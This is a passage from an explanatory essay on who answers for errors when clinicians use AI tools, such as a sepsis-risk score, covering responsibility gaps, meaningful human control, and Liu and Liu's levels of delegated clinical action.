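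The Texas figures do not show how many of those reversals were right. The reviewers also had advantages that a nurse may lack, since no patient was waiting in front of them and their job was to reconsider the result. The case is stronger evidence that the conditions of oversight matter than that oversight works in general. It also shows the value of recording both the machine's answer and the final one, because without both, nobody would know how much the reviewers had changed.

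Green's proposal would require a hospital to test whether nurses can catch bad sepsis scores before writing a policy that relies on them to do so. The hospital could insert a few known errors into a simulation with the usual screen and a realistic number of patients. If nurses caught only one error in five, making them "responsible for the final decision" would not make the system safe.

### Why someone still has to answer for each case

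The reply to Elish and Green is that harm happens to particular people. If the man nearly dies of an infection, his wife is unlikely to be satisfied to hear that the hospital's model performs well on average. She will want to know what happened to him and why. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias warned of a "responsibility gap", in which a machine that learns does harm that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Moving all responsibility to institutions could produce a similar gap in the care of individual patients.

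The nurse also knows things the institution does not, such as what the wife said about the man's confusion. If nobody had to account for using such facts, staff would have less reason to look for them.

This is a good argument for expecting the nurse to give reasons, but a much weaker one for blaming her for every error. She can explain what she saw, what the screen showed and why she acted as she did. Someone else has to answer for the hospital's choice of a cut-off that missed a fifth of sepsis cases, and for the developer's decision to let antibiotic orders raise the score, because she can't explain why they made those choices.

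Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to divide responsibility in a 2018 paper on "meaningful human control". One of their conditions is that a system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and likely effects, and who understands that others may hold them responsible. That person can be a designer, a manager or an operator. On this account, a nurse doesn't need to understand how a model uses 66 inputs, as long as someone at the hospital or the developer does and accepts responsibility for the model.

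The FDA's four recommendations divide in much the same way. Knowing the intended patients, the inputs and what is missing could help the nurse justify her decision about one man. She might say that the score used neither a blood count nor his wife's remark. An account of the training data and validation studies would help her much less with his case, but the hospital needs it to justify buying the model and setting the alert level. Putting all of this on the nurse's screen would make her look accountable for choices the hospital made.

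### What clinicians expect from their institutions

Clinicians may already divide responsibility in this way. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed the Dutch interviews about what clinicians and AI experts want to know, to see how the participants understood responsibility. The participants largely left trust and accountability to institutions. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about how to act on an output, but they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty.

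Relying on an institution is reasonable if it has tested the model and will stand behind staff who follow its instructions. It is risky if each side assumes that the other is checking. For example, a hospital may count on its nurses to catch bad scores while the nurses assume the hospital has already removed them. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that health care providers raised a similar worry about the American disclosure rule, warning that they would have to verify capabilities that certification used to cover.

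The reanalysis is limited evidence of what clinicians in general believe. It reused the original study's small set of interviews, all from 2024, and interpreted them using theories about how institutions shape knowledge. It also can't show whether the clinicians' employers had accepted the responsibility that the clinicians left to them.

### Approving an order that software has prepared

Accountability becomes harder to assign when software does more than give advice. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of authority for clinical AI. The table gives an invented sepsis example for each level.

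| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays the patient's recent readings |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It warns of possible sepsis and suggests tests |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares an order for antibiotics, and a doctor approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It orders a blood test itself, within limits the hospital has set |
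| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It adjusts treatment as the patient's condition changes |

The levels apply to a particular action in a particular setting, not to a whole product. The same software might be at A1 when it warns about sepsis and at A2 when it drafts the order for antibiotics.

At A2, Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorization for each case before the software can carry out the action. To approve an antibiotic order, a doctor would need to know why the software suspects infection, which drug and dose it proposes, and what makes them safe or unsafe for this patient, such as his allergies and kidney function. She would also need to know if any of those facts were missing or out of date. A list of the inputs behind his sepsis score might explain only the suspected infection, because the model that predicts sepsis may not be the one that chooses the drug.

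An order is easier to check than a prediction in one respect, because the doctor can compare the drug with recorded allergies before the patient receives it. But if approving a prepared order takes one click and writing a different one takes two minutes, a busy doctor has a reason not to look for problems. The log would record that she authorized the treatment, but not whether she had read the order. Liu and Liu's proposal therefore includes controls for effective human review.

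At A3, no clinician approves the individual action at the time. If the software fails to order a blood test for the man with the painful hip, the nurse can't explain a decision she never saw. Under Liu and Liu's proposal, the hospital would record what the software may do and under what conditions, and would link that authority to evidence from the place where the software is used. If the conditions no longer held, the hospital would reduce or suspend the software's authority. The people who granted that authority would then have to explain why they let the software act alone and why they didn't stop it sooner.
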